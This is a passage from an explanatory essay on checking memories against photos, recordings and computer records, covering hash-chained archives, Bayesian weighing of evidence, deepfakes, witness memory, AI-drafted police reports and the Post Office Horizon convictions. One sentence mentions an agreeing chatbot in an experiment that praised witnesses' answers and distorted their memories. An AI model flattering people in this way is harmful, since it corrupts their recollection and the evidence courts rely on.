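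An intruder could still replace the whole archive with an old backup, in which every code is valid but the latest pictures are missing. The researchers' remedy is to record the code for the current TAIL in a public ledger from time to time.

The prototype took about seven seconds to add a picture to the series. A computer took about 22 seconds to check a day's 2,880 pictures and about 11 minutes to check a month's. That would be fast enough for an occasional check, but the researchers tested speed and battery life, not whether people would use the system or notice its warnings.

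The design guards against tampering by an intruder better than against tampering by you. Because you have the key, you can delete a picture and renumber everything after it, which the researchers describe as a way to hide a deletion from others. To convince Ana that you hadn't done this, you would need a record of the series that you had deposited elsewhere before the argument.

Bexheti and colleagues acknowledge that their camera, like other signing cameras, would sign a staged scene or a picture held up to the lens. They therefore go too far when they say that the second requirement ensures an accurate record of the event.

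### Practice at the Starling Lab and in ProofMode

The Starling Lab's *Preserving History in the Age of AI* describes how the lab applied similar methods to old photographs. The lab digitised 131 slides of the 1989 US invasion of Panama from the photojournalist Christopher Morris's collection of nearly 700,000 images. It hashed each file as it entered the archive, stored the files on several networks, signed each piece of information about them and timestamped the results with OpenTimestamps.

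The lab's example record gives a creation time in December 1989, but its timestamp is from November 2024, so the cryptography proves only that the file and its description existed by then. The evidence for 1989 comes from other sources, including the slides themselves, the writing on their plastic frames, Morris's passport stamps and magazine articles from the time.

For this reason, the lab also linked a well-known picture of a shouting soldier to its contact sheet, Morris's press credentials and a recording in which Morris describes the scene. The lab says these links show when somebody has taken the picture out of context, but someone who sees a copy without the links on social media gets no warning unless they check it against the archive.

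You can do something similar with the dinner photo by storing it with the restaurant bill, the messages arranging the dinner and the pictures taken just before and after. This helps most when the items come from independent sources. If you wrote all of them yourself, storing them together doesn't make them more reliable.

ProofMode, an app from the Guardian Project, collects some of this context automatically. The project's *Combating “Fake News” With a Smartphone “Proof Mode”* (2017) explains that the app runs in the background, hashes and signs each photo or video as you take it, and records data such as location and nearby wifi and mobile networks. The app leaves the original file unchanged and saves the proof in a separate one. ProofMode added support for OpenTimestamps in March 2025. Starling Lab's *ProofMode Authentication* describes the lab's work on bringing the app's checks to secure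 messaging.

ProofMode works with ordinary phone cameras, but someone who takes control of the phone might feed it false data. The Guardian Project warns that the app has not had a full technical, security or legal audit and that its proofs are untested in court.

### What the archive can't show

A timestamp proves that a file existed at a certain time, but not that its contents are true. If you misheard Ana at dinner and wrote "Ana promised to repay me by March" the next day, the archive will preserve your mistake.

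You could also have lied. Todd gives the example of someone who wants to prove what a colleague wrote in an online chat a year ago. If that person had known the chat would matter, they could have timestamped two conflicting versions and later shown only the one that suited them. You could do the same with two notes about Ana, and both timestamps would be valid.

A timestamp is therefore most convincing on a document that nobody knew would matter later. Haber and Stornetta call such documents "tamper-unpredictable". If you add all your photos every month, Ana can hardly argue that you altered one in March to win an argument that began in October. A note about the loan, timestamped on its own, is weaker evidence because you clearly expected it to matter.

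Regular entries also help reveal omissions. Haber and Stornetta suggest that a company hash each day's documents into a log and timestamp the log, so that it can later check whether any are missing. At home, you could make an entry every month, even when you have nothing to add. If June's entry is missing, anyone who looks at the archive can ask why, though the reason may be that you were on holiday.

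This reveals a missing entry or a file deleted after you listed it, but not a photo you never added. If Ana also said at the same dinner that the money was a gift, and you left that out of your note, the chain would still be complete.

If you start an archive this month with 20 years of family photos, it can't reveal edits made before the first timestamp. The photos are still worth including, with a record of when you added them and where they came from, because you will be able to detect later changes.

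### Costs of a complete record

**Lost keys.** Hashes and timestamps don't require you to keep a secret, which is a good reason to rely on them at home. If you encrypt the archive and lose the password, you lose everything in it. If you sign your records, someone may steal your key and sign false ones. A timestamp from before the theft shows that a signature is older than the theft. Bexheti and colleagues left it to future research to work out how to move to a new camera after losing the old one.

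**Changes of format.** You may need to convert files as old formats disappear, and converting a file changes its hash. You can solve this by keeping the original and adding the new version as a separate entry that includes the original's hash. If you delete the original, you can no longer prove that the converted file shows the same picture.

**Other people's privacy.** An archive of your life also records other people. Davies and colleagues point out that secretly recording conversations is a crime in many countries, and ask who owns the record of a meeting between three people. If Ana doesn't want you to keep a recording of her, having a hash that can show it is unaltered doesn't give you the right to keep it.

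Bexheti and colleagues offer a partial solution for sharing photos. Their camera divides each picture into small tiles and hashes them separately, so the owner can black out a stranger's face or a laptop screen before sharing the picture. The recipient can confirm that the other tiles are original and see which ones changed. The method doesn't work for cropping or adjusting colours, and the owner still has the full picture.

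Davies and colleagues note that forgetting helps people recover from emotional events, and you may not want to keep every photo of a former partner. If you delete a photo from a hash archive but leave its hash in the list, you can still verify the rest of the archive. The list will show that something is gone, but not what it was unless the file name reveals it, so neutral file names help.

Somebody could guess the wording of a short note, hash the guess and compare the two hashes. Adding a line of random characters to the note before you hash it prevents this. If no other copy exists, deleting the note also deletes the random characters.

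Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues (2009) warn in *Vanish* that carelessness, theft and legal action can all expose archived personal data. Bexheti (2019), in *A Privacy-aware and Secure System for Human Memory Augmentation*, adds that a breach of a detailed record could damage someone's reputation or help an attacker find them. A complete archive also makes it harder to share only part of it. If you show Ana one photo and prove that it belongs to a series, she may reasonably ask to see the rest.

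These drawbacks are a reason to keep less. A few photos and a note from each important occasion expose you and your family much less than a continuous lifelog, and you are more likely to keep up the routine.

### A version for a household

Most families don't need a special camera or a Merkle tree. This routine covers the main risks:

1. Save new photos and recordings in a folder of originals, and never edit anything in it. Make any edits on copies. Keep the audio of an important conversation as well as the transcript and summary.
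2. After an important occasion, add a short dated note. Write down who was there, what they said and what you are unsure about, before you look at the photos or ask an assistant.
3. Once a month, use a program to list every file with its hash. Put the hash of last month's list at the top of the new one, which chains the lists together.
4. Timestamp the list, and save the completed proof beside it.
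5. Copy everything to a drive that you unplug afterwards.
6. Give another copy to someone you trust who doesn't share your accounts. If the files are too private, encrypt them or send only the hash of the list.

Comparing the new list with the old one before each monthly copy shows whether any existing files have changed. New files should appear, but the hashes of existing files should stay the same. If one has changed, it helps to find out why before overwriting the good version on the offline drive. The cause may be harmless, such as a program that added a caption to the file.

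If this is too much work, the copy held by someone else is the part to keep. If your brother had saved the dinner photo on his own computer that night, you could now check, without any hashes, whether Ana was in it. A link to your shared album wouldn't be enough, because it might show him the edited version.

For a promise about money, you can also message Ana the next day to thank her for offering to repay the loan by March. Her reply will show whether she understood the conversation the same way, and you will both have a copy of the messages.

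## Weighing a memory against a record that contradicts it

If you never sent Ana that message, you may have only your memory of her at the table and a photo that doesn't show her. Neither settles by itself whether she was there, but you can treat both as evidence and work out how strongly each one counts for or against it.

### The odds rule

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. If the odds that Ana was at the dinner are 4 to 1, there is an 80 percent chance that she was there. A rule from probability theory, Bayes's theorem, gives the effect of new evidence:

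new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = chance of this evidence if the claim is true / chance of this evidence if the claim is false

The old odds are the odds you would have given the claim before you saw the evidence. A likelihood ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The new odds become the old odds for the next piece of evidence.

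Suppose that from memory alone you put the odds that Ana was there at 4 to 1. If she was there, you might put the chance that the photo doesn't show her at 0.3, since she may have been holding the camera or sitting outside the frame. If she wasn't, that chance is about 0.95 rather than 1, because the photo could show a lookalike or somebody could have added her.

You then find the restaurant bill, which lists the number of covers (place settings) you would expect if Ana had been there. You estimate the chance of seeing that number at 0.8 if she was there and 0.1 if she wasn't.

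| Evidence | Chance if Ana was there | Chance if she wasn't | Likelihood ratio | Odds that she was there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your memory | | | | 4 to 1 |
| Photo without Ana | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 1.3 to 1 |
| Bill with the right number of covers | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 10 to 1 |

The photo lowers the probability from 80 to 56 percent, and the bill raises it to 91 percent. You would get the same result if you had found the bill first.

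These numbers are guesses, but making them forces you to consider both chances. It is easy to forget that a dinner with Ana would often produce a photo without her, just as a dinner without her would.

The most important question about evidence is often how likely it would be if the claim were false. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) makes this point about scientific results produced with generative AI. Correct results usually look convincing, so the strength of that evidence depends on how often wrong results look convincing too. AI makes convincing wrong results common, and sharper images or more fluent text don't add any evidence.

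The bill's value as evidence depends on how the restaurant counts covers. If it charges for everyone on the booking, the number might be the same even if Ana cancelled that afternoon. Raising the 0.1 to 0.6 to allow for this cuts the likelihood ratio from 8 to 1.3 and leaves final odds of only 1.7 to 1.

### Why the sources must be independent

You can multiply likelihood ratios like this only if the sources are independent, meaning that their errors don't share a cause. Suppose a photo app writes the caption "Family dinner, Ana not present" from the photo alone. The photo doesn't show whether Ana was at home or just outside the frame, so the app is equally likely to write the caption either way. If that probability is 0.9, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, and the odds don't change.

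Kamitani and Shirakawa state as a general limit that later processing can preserve or lose the information about an event in the original record, but can't add to it. A caption may still help you notice something in a photo, such as Ana's reflection in a window, but then the evidence is the reflection, which you can check in the photo.

The limit doesn't apply if whoever wrote the caption had information that isn't in the photo. If your brother wrote "Ana was parking the car", the caption draws on his memory as well as the picture. An assistant that has read your messages might also have such information, but if that is only your own earlier claim that Ana was there, you would be counting your memory twice.

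Two services that draw on one account have the same problem. Suppose your photo app and an assistant connected to it both indicate that Ana wasn't at the dinner. If you counted them as separate sources, you would multiply by 0.32 twice for the same photo, and the odds would go from 4 to 1 that she was there to 2.5 to 1 that she wasn't.

Different files can also miss the same thing. If Ana was outside the frame in one picture, she was probably outside it in another taken from the same chair a second later. A photo from the other end of the table would be more useful. To judge whether two sources are independent, it helps to assume that one is wrong and ask whether the other would probably be wrong too.

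People can share errors as well. If your brother has been hearing you describe the dinner for two years, his agreement may add little. Someone who was there but has never heard about the loan is a better source.

Some legal systems require independent corroboration. In Scotland, one witness's testimony can't prove a crucial fact in a criminal case without support from a second independent source, as *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) notes.

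The way you search also affects what a find is worth. Kamitani and Shirakawa compare this to fishing many times and reporting only the biggest catch. Suppose 2 percent of pictures from that restaurant contain a blurred figure who could pass for Ana. If you look through 50 of them, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ = 0.64

You would therefore probably find an "Ana" even if she had been at home. If you find one, it makes sense to keep track of how many pictures you searched.

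### What your own memory can tell you

The calculation started with odds of 4 to 1 from memory, and you need some basis for a number like that. One clue is whether you can give a specific reason for believing the memory.

*Memory justifications provide valid indicators of retrieval accuracy across time* (Gamoran, Raz Groman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 421 people. Each learned two lists of 16 words, then recalled one list after a minute and a half and the other after a day. For every word they recalled, they explained why they thought it had been on the list. Someone might give a specific reason for remembering "pearls", such as having made up a story about a necklace. "I just remembered it" didn't count as a specific reason.

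Words with a specific reason were correct 94 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for words without one. After the researchers allowed for the delay and for differences between people, the odds of being correct were 3.8 times as high for words with a specific reason. This advantage was about the same at both delays.

When people gave a specific reason for remembering a word, their accuracy fell from 99 percent after a minute and a half to 82 percent after a day. Their reasons for correct words were just as detailed after a day, so you can't tell from detail alone how much less reliable a memory has become. People did use more tentative language after a day.

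"Ana complained about the cold soup and I gave her my bread" is a better reason to believe Ana was at the dinner than "Ana always comes", which is a guess from habit that you could make without remembering anything. Still, nobody tried to mislead the people in this experiment, and they waited only a day. The students who falsely remembered a balloon ride also gave plausible details, so a specific reason is weaker evidence if you have seen a doctored photo or heard the story from someone else.

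Confidence and hesitation are also evidence of whether a memory is accurate. In *Predicting Accuracy in Eyewitness Testimonies With Memory Retrieval Effort and Confidence*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and Jönsson (2019) showed 22 students a one-minute film of a stabbing and interviewed them about it. The students were more confident in correct details than in incorrect ones. When they were right, they also made fewer pauses of more than two seconds and used fewer hedges such as "I think" or "maybe". Each extra hedge roughly halved the odds that a detail was correct.

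These signals probably work because accurate memories tend to come to mind more easily, but practice can also make a memory come easily. Gustafsson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people saw possible answers to general-knowledge questions before a test. They later gave those answers faster and more confidently, whether or not the answers were right. If you have told the story of Ana's promise twenty times, it will come easily even if it is wrong. How easily it came the first time is more informative, which is another reason to write an early note and leave the hedges in.

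None of this gives you exact odds for a dinner two years ago. An accuracy of 82 percent means odds of 4.6 to 1, which happens to be close to the 4 to 1 in the example, but results from word lists don't measure how reliable your memory of a family meal is. It is safer to try a range. If your memory gave odds of only 2 to 1, the photo and the bill would raise the odds to about 5 to 1. Starting from 8 to 1, the odds would rise to about 20 to 1. Ana was probably there in either case.

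### Recordings as a backstop

People often assume that a recording is more reliable than a memory. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), the philosopher Regina Rini explains why this has usually been reasonable and why it may stop being so. She argues that recordings support people's trust in what others tell them, and that they do this in two ways.

Recordings can correct false statements, as when an Oval Office tape showed that President Nixon had lied about the Watergate cover-up. People also speak more carefully when they know a recording might exist, and Rini thinks this effect is more important. Ana may be less likely to deny a promise if she thinks your phone was recording.

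Rini illustrates the authority of photos with a painting of a temple at Agrigento in Sicily. Rini had been there and felt that something in the painting was wrong, but couldn't say what. A photo confirmed Rini's memory. The painter had shown the temple from an angle that doesn't exist. On this view, a painting is like testimony, since you depend on the painter's skill and honesty, while looking at a photo is closer to seeing the place yourself.

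Rini fears that deepfakes will reduce recordings to the level of testimony. Recordings would then be "only as reliable as the reputation of their creator", and one person's video could no longer settle a dispute with someone else. This would happen if people learned to dismiss genuine recordings, even if they never believed a fake.

*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) uses the term "synthetic doubt" for challenging evidence on the grounds that AI may have made or altered it. Ana could raise such a doubt about your recording of her promise. You could raise the same doubt about a recording that showed you telling her to keep the money, and your doubt might be sincere.

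Fakes could also make a second recording weaker evidence. In 2016 a reporter accused Donald Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing her arm. The campaign said none of the many cameras present had captured it, but reporters then found two videos that showed it from different angles. The videos were persuasive partly because nobody could easily have faked both overnight. Now that one person can generate matching videos, it matters more that the recordings come from people who didn't work together.

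Rini also warns against expecting too much of a genuine recording. Investigators of President Kennedy's assassination tried to fit all three shots into Abraham Zapruder's short film. According to one later theory, the first shot came before Zapruder started filming. Similarly, if your recording of the dinner starts with the main course, it can't show that Ana promised nothing during the starters.

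Rini limits the argument to public events, because people didn't generally expect anyone to record their private conversations at home. That assumption is weaker now that phones and wearable devices can record and transcribe conversations, but many family promises are still not recorded.

### How much information a video carries

The philosopher Don Fallis told Northeastern University that people use videos to learn about events too distant in time or space to see for themselves. In his view, deepfakes reduce how much information people can get this way.

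In *Real Fakes*, Harris (2022) explains the argument with Fallis's snake example. The coral snake is venomous, and some harmless king snakes have similar colouring. Where both live, the colouring carries less information about whether a snake is dangerous. The amount depends on the two chances in the likelihood ratio, which are how likely a venomous snake is to have the colouring and how likely a harmless one is.

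The same reasoning shows which records lose the most. Suppose a video pans round the whole table and Ana isn't in it. If she was there, the chance of missing her might be only 0.02, so the video would change your odds from 4 to 1 in favour to about 12 to 1 against. Now suppose that, if the camera had captured her, there is a 10 percent chance that somebody would have erased her. The chance of a video without her then rises to 0.118:

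0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.118

The odds against her having been there fall from 12:1 to about 2:1. With the photo, the same 10 percent risk only raises the odds in favor of her having been there from 1.3:1 to 1.6:1, because even a real photo could easily have missed her. The possibility of fakery most weakens records that would otherwise have been decisive.

*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares and Artiga, 2022) replies to Fallis that deepfakes may increase the number of false videos and still be a negligible threat. The size of the threat depends on how common the fakes are. If the chance that somebody erased Ana were one in a thousand, the odds would still be about 11 to 1 against her having been there.

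Harris argues that fakes can threaten knowledge even if none exist, as long as they are likely to exist where you get your information. You can often judge that likelihood better in a family than online, because you know who had access to the video and who would gain from changing it. Those details give you a more useful estimate than the general fact that AI can erase people from videos.

### Records that make people doubt their past

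*Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (Rini and Cohen, 2022) considers what happens when people watch deepfakes of themselves, whereas most discussion of deepfakes concerns how they mislead an audience about somebody else.

In one thought experiment, a friend plays you a video from a year ago. It shows you slightly drunk in your usual pub, saying terrible things about another friend. You don't remember this, but you have sometimes thought those things, and you can't recall every evening in the pub. Even if you know the video might be fake, you can't be sure it is.

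Besides the doctored-video experiments, Rini and Cohen cite a study in which people chose their favourite brands and posed for photos with them. Later they saw edited photos of themselves with other brands, and many said those brands were their favourites.

Rini and Cohen think that very honest people would be especially vulnerable to a fake video of themselves making a promise. Someone who can't rule out having made the promise may decide to honour it. If Ana received money as a gift and somebody generated a recording of her agreeing to repay it, she might pay because she couldn't be sure she had never agreed.

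In Rini and Cohen's most extreme scenario, which they call panoptic gaslighting, an abuser posts many videos of the victim's life, each with a small change, until the victim doubts their memory in general. Rini and Cohen argue that this would damage the victim's self-respect and ability to resist pressure, because people need to trust their memory to stand up to others. On some theories of personal identity, it would also weaken the victim's connection to their past self.

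They call this the most speculative part of their argument and don't report a real case. The experiments with doctored videos lasted hours or days and concerned single actions. Nobody has tested whether a long series of altered videos makes people doubt their memory in general.

Comparing records from independent sources offers some protection against altered ones. Fifty videos from one person's account may be worth little more than one as evidence against your memory, because someone who altered one could have altered the rest. A single photo from somebody who doesn't know that person could be worth more than all fifty.

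### Did people ever trust the recording alone?

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, thinks Rini misunderstands why people could rely on recordings. On this view, people could trust news photos only because photographers, editors and publishers followed rules for making and using them, and punished those who broke the rules.

Habgood-Coote supports this with the history of faked photographs. In 1869, after photographs of supposed spirits had fooled some of the public, a New York newspaper asked who could trust a photograph from then on. Two years later, the photographer Eugène Appert faked scenes of atrocities by the Paris Commune, the city's revolutionary government, by combining pictures of actors, streets and real people's heads. Newspapers also routinely altered photos by hand. This became less acceptable as press photographers came to define their profession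 by accuracy, although the technology for faking photos still existed.

If Habgood-Coote is right, deepfakes make recordings less reliable but don't turn them into a different kind of evidence. On a Lawfare podcast, Gavin Wilde of the Carnegie Endowment similarly refers to an "institutional backstop" and discusses responses to deepfakes that rely less on technology.

Habgood-Coote also doubts that one kind of evidence has to support all the others. People may instead check sources against each other, so that none has to be beyond question. The odds rule works this way. Your memory and the photo count against each other, and the bill can make one more likely to be right, even though it is an imperfect record too.

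The objection is more reassuring about newspapers than about family albums. An editor can dismiss a photographer who fakes a picture, but nobody enforces a professional code on a relative who edits a family photo. A relative caught erasing Ana would still lose everyone's trust, but that sanction doesn't apply to a phone's automatic processing, where you depend on decisions by the company that designed it.

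Both sides give you reason not to favor the record by default. Daily Philosophy's *Deepfakes, deception, and distrust* suggests that when recordings conflict with memory, they may not prevail even most of the time. That seems too strong as a general rule. An old memory of a passing remark is weak evidence against the original audio, but a clear memory of who drove you home may be better evidence than a cropped photo.

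### An order of steps

When a record contradicts your memory, the order in which you check things matters, because looking at the record can change the memory.

1. **Write down what you remember before you look.** Include how sure you are and any specific reason. If you have already seen the record, note that too, because your memory may no longer be independent of it. Keep separate claims apart, since evidence that Ana was at the dinner doesn't show that she promised anything.
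2. **Find the earliest version.** Look for the photo before any edits, or the audio behind the summary. Check what it covers, and ask how likely you would be to have this record if your memory were right and if it were wrong. A warning from a detector is one more piece of evidence to weigh, and its false alarms limit what it is worth.
3. **Look for an independent source.** The cheap-strategy bias makes it tempting to ask another app, but that may only give you the same photo again. A bill, a message Ana sent to someone else that evening or a guest who hasn't heard your version is usually worth the extra effort.
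4. **Leave the question open if the evidence does.** If you have only the memory and the photo, the odds are 1.3 to 1, and choosing a side would mean claiming more than you know. You can tell Ana that you remember her being there but can't confirm it. Keep your original note as it is, in case something else turns up.

How sure you need to be depends on what you plan to do. Odds of 10 to 1 that Ana was at the dinner are good enough to ask her what she remembers about the loan. They still leave about one chance in eleven that she wasn't there, which is a lot if you are about to accuse her of lying.

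## Witnesses, police and courts

A family can leave the question of Ana's promise open, but a court has to reach a decision, and a wrong one can send somebody to prison. Suppose that on the way home from the dinner you saw a car hit a cyclist. A year may pass before you describe the crash to a jury. By then you may have watched a neighbour's video of it, and somebody may have sharpened that video with AI. Software may also have transcribed your police interview and drafted an officer's report.

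### Before the first statement

If a neighbour shows you a doorbell clip before the police arrive, you may later mistake what the camera recorded for what you saw, even if the clip is genuine. In *Memory Conformity* (2003), Gabbert, Memon and Allan showed each person in a pair a different video of the same crime. The videos were shot from different angles, and each included details missing from the other. After the partners discussed the crime, 71 percent reported something only their partner could have seen. The borrowed details were true, but a court that heard both witnesses would have thought both had seen them.

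Footage can also make a witness drop something true, as the gaps in the lifelogs did in the experiment by Adams and colleagues.

Police officers with body cameras face the same problem, and people disagree about when they should watch the footage. In 2014 the Police Executive Research Forum, an American policing organisation, recommended letting officers watch it before they make a statement. This helps them avoid honest mistakes that could later look like lies. In *The Illusion of Accuracy* (2017), two civil rights groups, the Leadership Conference and Upturn, argued that officers should write down what they remember before watching the video, then add a second report afterwards.

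The second approach, in which officers write a report before watching the footage, preserves more evidence. American courts judge an officer's use of force partly by what a reasonable officer would have perceived at the time, and a body camera doesn't record what the officer noticed or believed. Officers can still correct mistakes after watching the footage, but they can't recover the memory they had before they saw it. The drawback is that a lawyer may make a harmless difference between the two reports sound suspicious.

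The same order makes sense for you after the crash, as it did with the dinner photo.

### The interview and the officer's report

Software that transcribes or summarises an interview can make errors like those in the restaurant recording. It can also hide where a detail came from. Suppose an officer asks, "How fast was the red car going when it jumped the light?" and you answer, "About forty." A summary might read, "The witness saw a red car jump the light at about forty." You never mentioned the light, but anyone who reads the summary will think you did. They would need the audio, or a full transcript with the questions, to find out that the detail came from the officer.

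An AI interviewer that praised your answers could do further damage, as the agreeing chatbot did in the robbery experiment. Research on memory blindness also suggests you might miss a wrong sentence when you check your statement, and later remember it as your own.

In 2024 the body-camera company Axon introduced Draft One, which uses a camera's audio to write the first draft of a police report for an officer to edit. Relying on sound alone can cause errors. Police in Heber City, Utah, told the television station Fox 13 that an AI-drafted report said an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. An officer would be less likely to notice a more plausible error, such as one man's threat being attributed to another.

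California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 1, 2026, sets rules for such reports:

- The report must name the AI program and disclose that AI wrote all or part of it.
- The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are true.
- The police agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report.
- It must also keep a record of who used the program and which footage the draft came from.

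The rule about drafts matters because Axon designed Draft One not to store them, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025. With the first draft, a defence lawyer can see what the officer changed and compare both versions with the footage. Utah's 2025 law requires disclosure that AI was used and a check by the officer. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, told police in 2024 that they would not accept reports written with AI.

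But the California law preserves the software's first draft without requiring officers to write down what they remember before they read it. An officer who adopts a sentence from the draft may sincerely testify to it a year later.

### Judging a witness by watching them

If your memory of the crash has changed by the time of the trial, the jury probably won't be able to tell. In *Do False Memories Look Real?*, Shaw (2020) tested this with videos from the experiment in which interviewers persuaded students that they had committed a crime or been through another upsetting event as teenagers. In the videos, eight of those students each described one event that their parents had confirmed and one that never happened. One young woman, for example, described an injury that needed stitches and an assault she had never committed.

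Viewers watched the same person describe both events, for about ten minutes each, and judged after each account whether the event had happened. Shaw then told them that one of the two memories was false and asked which.

| Judgement | Canada (124 viewers) | UK (82 viewers) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the true memory as true | 61% | 63% |
| Recognised the false memory as false | 57% | 44% |
| Picked the false memory out of the two | 65% | 32% |

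Guessing would be right half the time, and neither result for recognising false memories differed reliably from that, although the Canadian data only weakly favoured guessing over some small ability. When viewers knew that one memory was false, the Canadians did better than chance and the British did worse. Some of the British viewers had only sound or only pictures. Those with only sound recognised 32 percent of the false memories, but the type of recording made no reliable difference.

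Shaw also asked viewers which cues they had relied on, such as the speaker's words or tone of voice. No single cue was associated with correct answers in both studies.

Eight speakers are a small sample, and nearly all the viewers were students. Unlike a jury, the viewers heard no cross-examination and saw no other evidence. Even the critics who estimated a lower rate of false memories in the original experiment classified the eight accounts in these videos as false memories.

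False memories can differ from true ones on average. In an experiment that Drouin and colleagues describe, 77 students tried to recall a serious childhood event, such as an animal attack, that had never happened. Those who came to remember it described it with less detail and less confidence than they did real events. A juror who hears a witness describe only one crash cannot make this comparison.

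A court can therefore learn more from your first account, and from a list of what you had seen by then, than from how convincing you are in the witness box. Preparing for the trial can move your testimony further from that first account. Witnesses commonly reread their statements beforehand, and a lawyer might give you an AI summary of the case or play you the video again. There is good reason to keep whatever you read, because in US federal courts the other side can ask to see a document that a witness used to refresh their memory. The judge can refuse if the witness read it only before testifying.

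### The Post Office Horizon case

In Britain, courts repeatedly trusted computer records over people who were telling the truth about their own work. Subpostmasters run local post offices, usually as small businesses. Around 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon in their branches, an accounting system from the company that became Fujitsu's British arm. Horizon recorded each sale, payment and delivery of cash and calculated how much money the branch should have. If the subpostmaster counted less than that, the system showed a shortfall.

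Faults in the software could produce a shortfall when no money was missing. In 2015 an employee from the branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, was recording an £8,000 cash transfer when the screen froze. They pressed Enter several more times, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, which left the branch £24,000 short on paper. Fujitsu staff could also change a branch's accounts remotely, although the Post Office denied this for years.

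The Post Office held subpostmasters responsible for shortfalls, so many paid from their savings or borrowed from relatives. Helpline staff told many callers that nobody else was having trouble. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

One of them was Seema Misra, who ran the post office in West Byfleet, Surrey. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison although she was pregnant. Her defence had argued that Horizon was at fault and had asked for more of its data. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution.

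Misra knew that nobody had taken the money, but that didn't explain the figure on the screen. Counting the cash again would only have confirmed the shortfall, because the error was in the expected total. Most of the evidence that could have cleared subpostmasters was in the same system used to accuse them, and the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled the detailed records needed to show where the total came from.

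A single denial looked weak, since a thief would also deny stealing, but hundreds of people who had never met were describing the same unexplained shortfalls. A fault in the system they all used would explain that better than widespread theft by subpostmasters, so the denials were much stronger evidence together. Former subpostmaster Alan Bates helped bring these people together. He and 554 others began a High Court action against the Post Office, as Computer Weekly recounts, and in 2019 the judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts.

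The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others in April 2021. Appeals were slow, so Parliament passed an Act that quashed hundreds more convictions at once on May 24, 2024. By then some of the subpostmasters had died. Global Relay's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence* lists imprisonment, bankruptcy, divorce and suicide among the consequences for them and their families.

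Some cases are still open. An earlier program called Capture, which ran on floppy disks instead of a network, also produced false shortfalls. In the *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2026), Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, said the first Capture case was on its way to the Court of Appeal and the Post Office was opposing it. The Department for Work and Pensions separately prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefits fraud. *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (Computer Weekly, 2026) reports delays in the reviews of those cases.

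### The English presumption about computers

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) quotes the classic statement of the rule, which is about mechanical instruments. The comparison is poor because the Post Office's Horizon system could be right in most branches and wrong in one, unlike a stopped clock, which is wrong for everyone who looks at it.

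Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed it in 2000, and the presumption that computers work properly took its place, according to the Law Gazette. The Post Office had favoured a less demanding rule in its 1995 response to a consultation on the change by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform.

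A defendant can overturn the presumption with evidence of a fault. For subpostmasters this was nearly circular, because they needed the records to find the fault that would let them challenge those records. Baroness Kidron raised the same problem about any new rule in the March 2026 debate, asking how people could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

Bringing back section 69 might not be enough. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish told the House of Lords in February 2026 about a postmistress in Northumberland who had just received a letter overturning her conviction. The Post Office had prosecuted her in 1998, when section 69 was still in force.

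Reform has moved slowly. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice published *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence on the presumption. The ministry's page for this consultation still gave no outcome in September 2026. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment that would have abolished the presumption. Courts could then have admitted computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

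The Ministry of Justice worries about delay, because fraud cases can involve thousands of digital documents and many prosecutions for sexual offences also rely on digital evidence. Lord Arbuthnot replied that France, Germany and India all demand more proof that computer evidence is reliable, and that their criminal courts still function. The amendment would have addressed much of the ministry's concern, since prosecutors wouldn't have had to prove anything about records that both sides accepted.

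Chakrabarti withdrew it after the minister indicated that the government would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts handle cases. The bill became law in April without it. Those rules could give defendants more information and more time to challenge a record, but they may not be able to remove the presumption. In June the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) agreed that its rules could not decide whether expert evidence is admissible, because the common law governs that. The same limit may apply to computer evidence.

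The ministry also wants any reform to cover what software, including AI, generates, but not what a device merely captures or records, according to the Expert Witness Institute's *Call for evidence Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). A modern phone can do both in one picture, for example if AI zoom rebuilds the licence plate of the car that hit the cyclist. A court that treated that picture as a simple recording would presume that the plate was right.

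Courts themselves depend on fallible software. The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* refers to a fault in the English courts' computer system that caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or hidden.

### Video enhanced with AI

In 2024, the judge in *State of Washington v. Puloka* had to decide what to do with a video that had been openly altered with AI. Prosecutors had charged Joshua Puloka with shooting three people dead outside a bar near Seattle, and he claimed self-defence. His lawyers offered a bystander's phone video that a video editor had sharpened with AI software.

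The judge excluded the software's version of the video because it showed its model's estimate of what should be in the picture, not what had happened, and because the defence hadn't shown that specialists in forensic video accepted the method. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025), the judge also found that the risk of prejudice outweighed the video's value as evidence, partly because such a vivid version would capture the jury's attention.

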